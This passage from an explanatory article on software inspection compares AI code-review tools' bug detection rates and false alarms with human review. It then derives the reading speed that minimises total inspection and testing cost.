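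The effect is even larger for whole projects. When Paina and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to audit each of 20 projects in a single session, it found 0.6 percent of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. When they divided the files into small groups and gave each group its own session with background information, it found 7.9 percent. The second method found 13 times as many bugs but cost 4.5 times as much, so this is not a fixed-budget comparison. Unlike a person's hours, though, a tool's budget can grow with the length of the work at modest cost.

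Running the same tool repeatedly helps less than one might expect, because the runs mostly miss the same bugs. One run of the model Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9 percent of the maintainers' bugs on average, and five runs combined found 26.7 percent. If each run had an independent 15.9 percent chance of finding each bug, five would have found 58 percent.

#### False alarms and human attention

Checking what a tool reports takes time from reading. Suppose it takes one of the four hours for the 800-line program. The reviewer then misses 53 percent of the remaining errors instead of 46, so the tool has to catch at least 13.5 percent of all errors to make up for the lost hour. At 3,200 lines it has to catch only about 6 percent, because the reviewer would have found few errors in that hour.

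Some tools could fail this test. Pereira and colleagues found that a commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, caught 8.1 percent of the known defects, although they classed 78 percent of its comments as useful. Those comments may include real errors outside the known set. False alarms can also be the main problem. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test on hardware designs, 11 of 12 models missed at most 3.5 percent of bugs, but models rejected between 2 and 59 percent of correct designs.

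Yang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which AI-generated reviews drew expert developers' attention to particular places. The developers found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. Under the rule of equal marginal returns, people should instead look hardest where the tool is weak. In Yang and colleagues' data, the agents were weaker when reviewing changes that fixed bugs, and on bugs that a reader can't see in the changed lines alone. Finding such bugs often requires understanding a lot of surrounding code, which is another reason for a person to examine fewer places in more depth.

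### The review rate that minimises total cost

All of these plans take the hours as given. McCann asks instead how many hours are worth paying for. Slow reading costs more labour, while fast reading leaves more errors for testers to find. For each line, the part of the cost that depends on speed is

D/r + T · d · 0.00075r,

where D is the total inspection labour for each hour of preparation and T is the extra labour that a missed error causes. In McCann's example D is 4. An error takes 20 hours to find and fix in testing and 4 hours to fix after an inspection, so T is 16. The cost is lowest at

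r = √(D / (0.00075 · d · T)),

which is about 91 lines per hour of preparation with 40 errors per thousand lines. Inspectors then catch 93 percent of the errors that inspection or testing ever finds.

This formula does not include length, so the best speed is the same for short and long programs with equal error densities, and the hours should grow in proportion to length. With s = 1, missed errors grow linearly, at about 2.7 per thousand lines. A 3,200-line program needs 35 hours of preparation and 140 hours of labour in total. That is 124 more hours of inspection labour than with four hours of preparation, but it prevents about 68 missed errors and saves roughly 1,090 hours of later work.

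Teams often read much faster than this. McCann considers teams that inspect about 600 lines at a time at 300 lines an hour and calculates that each inspection leads to 42 more hours of work in total than it would at the best speed. These figures come from the same simulated data as the linear formula, but the best speed depends little on that formula. Random search with k = 300 and c = 0.7 gives a best speed of about 85 lines an hour for the same costs. Missed errors again grow linearly, but at about 13 per thousand lines because of the detection ceiling.

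The best speed depends on error density and on the cost of a missed error. Under McCann's formula, if a missed error costs four times as much, inspectors should read half as fast. If an automated first pass halves the error density, they should read 41 percent faster, at about 129 lines an hour. Missed errors per line then fall by 29 percent instead of 50 percent, because the inspectors use part of the improvement to read faster.
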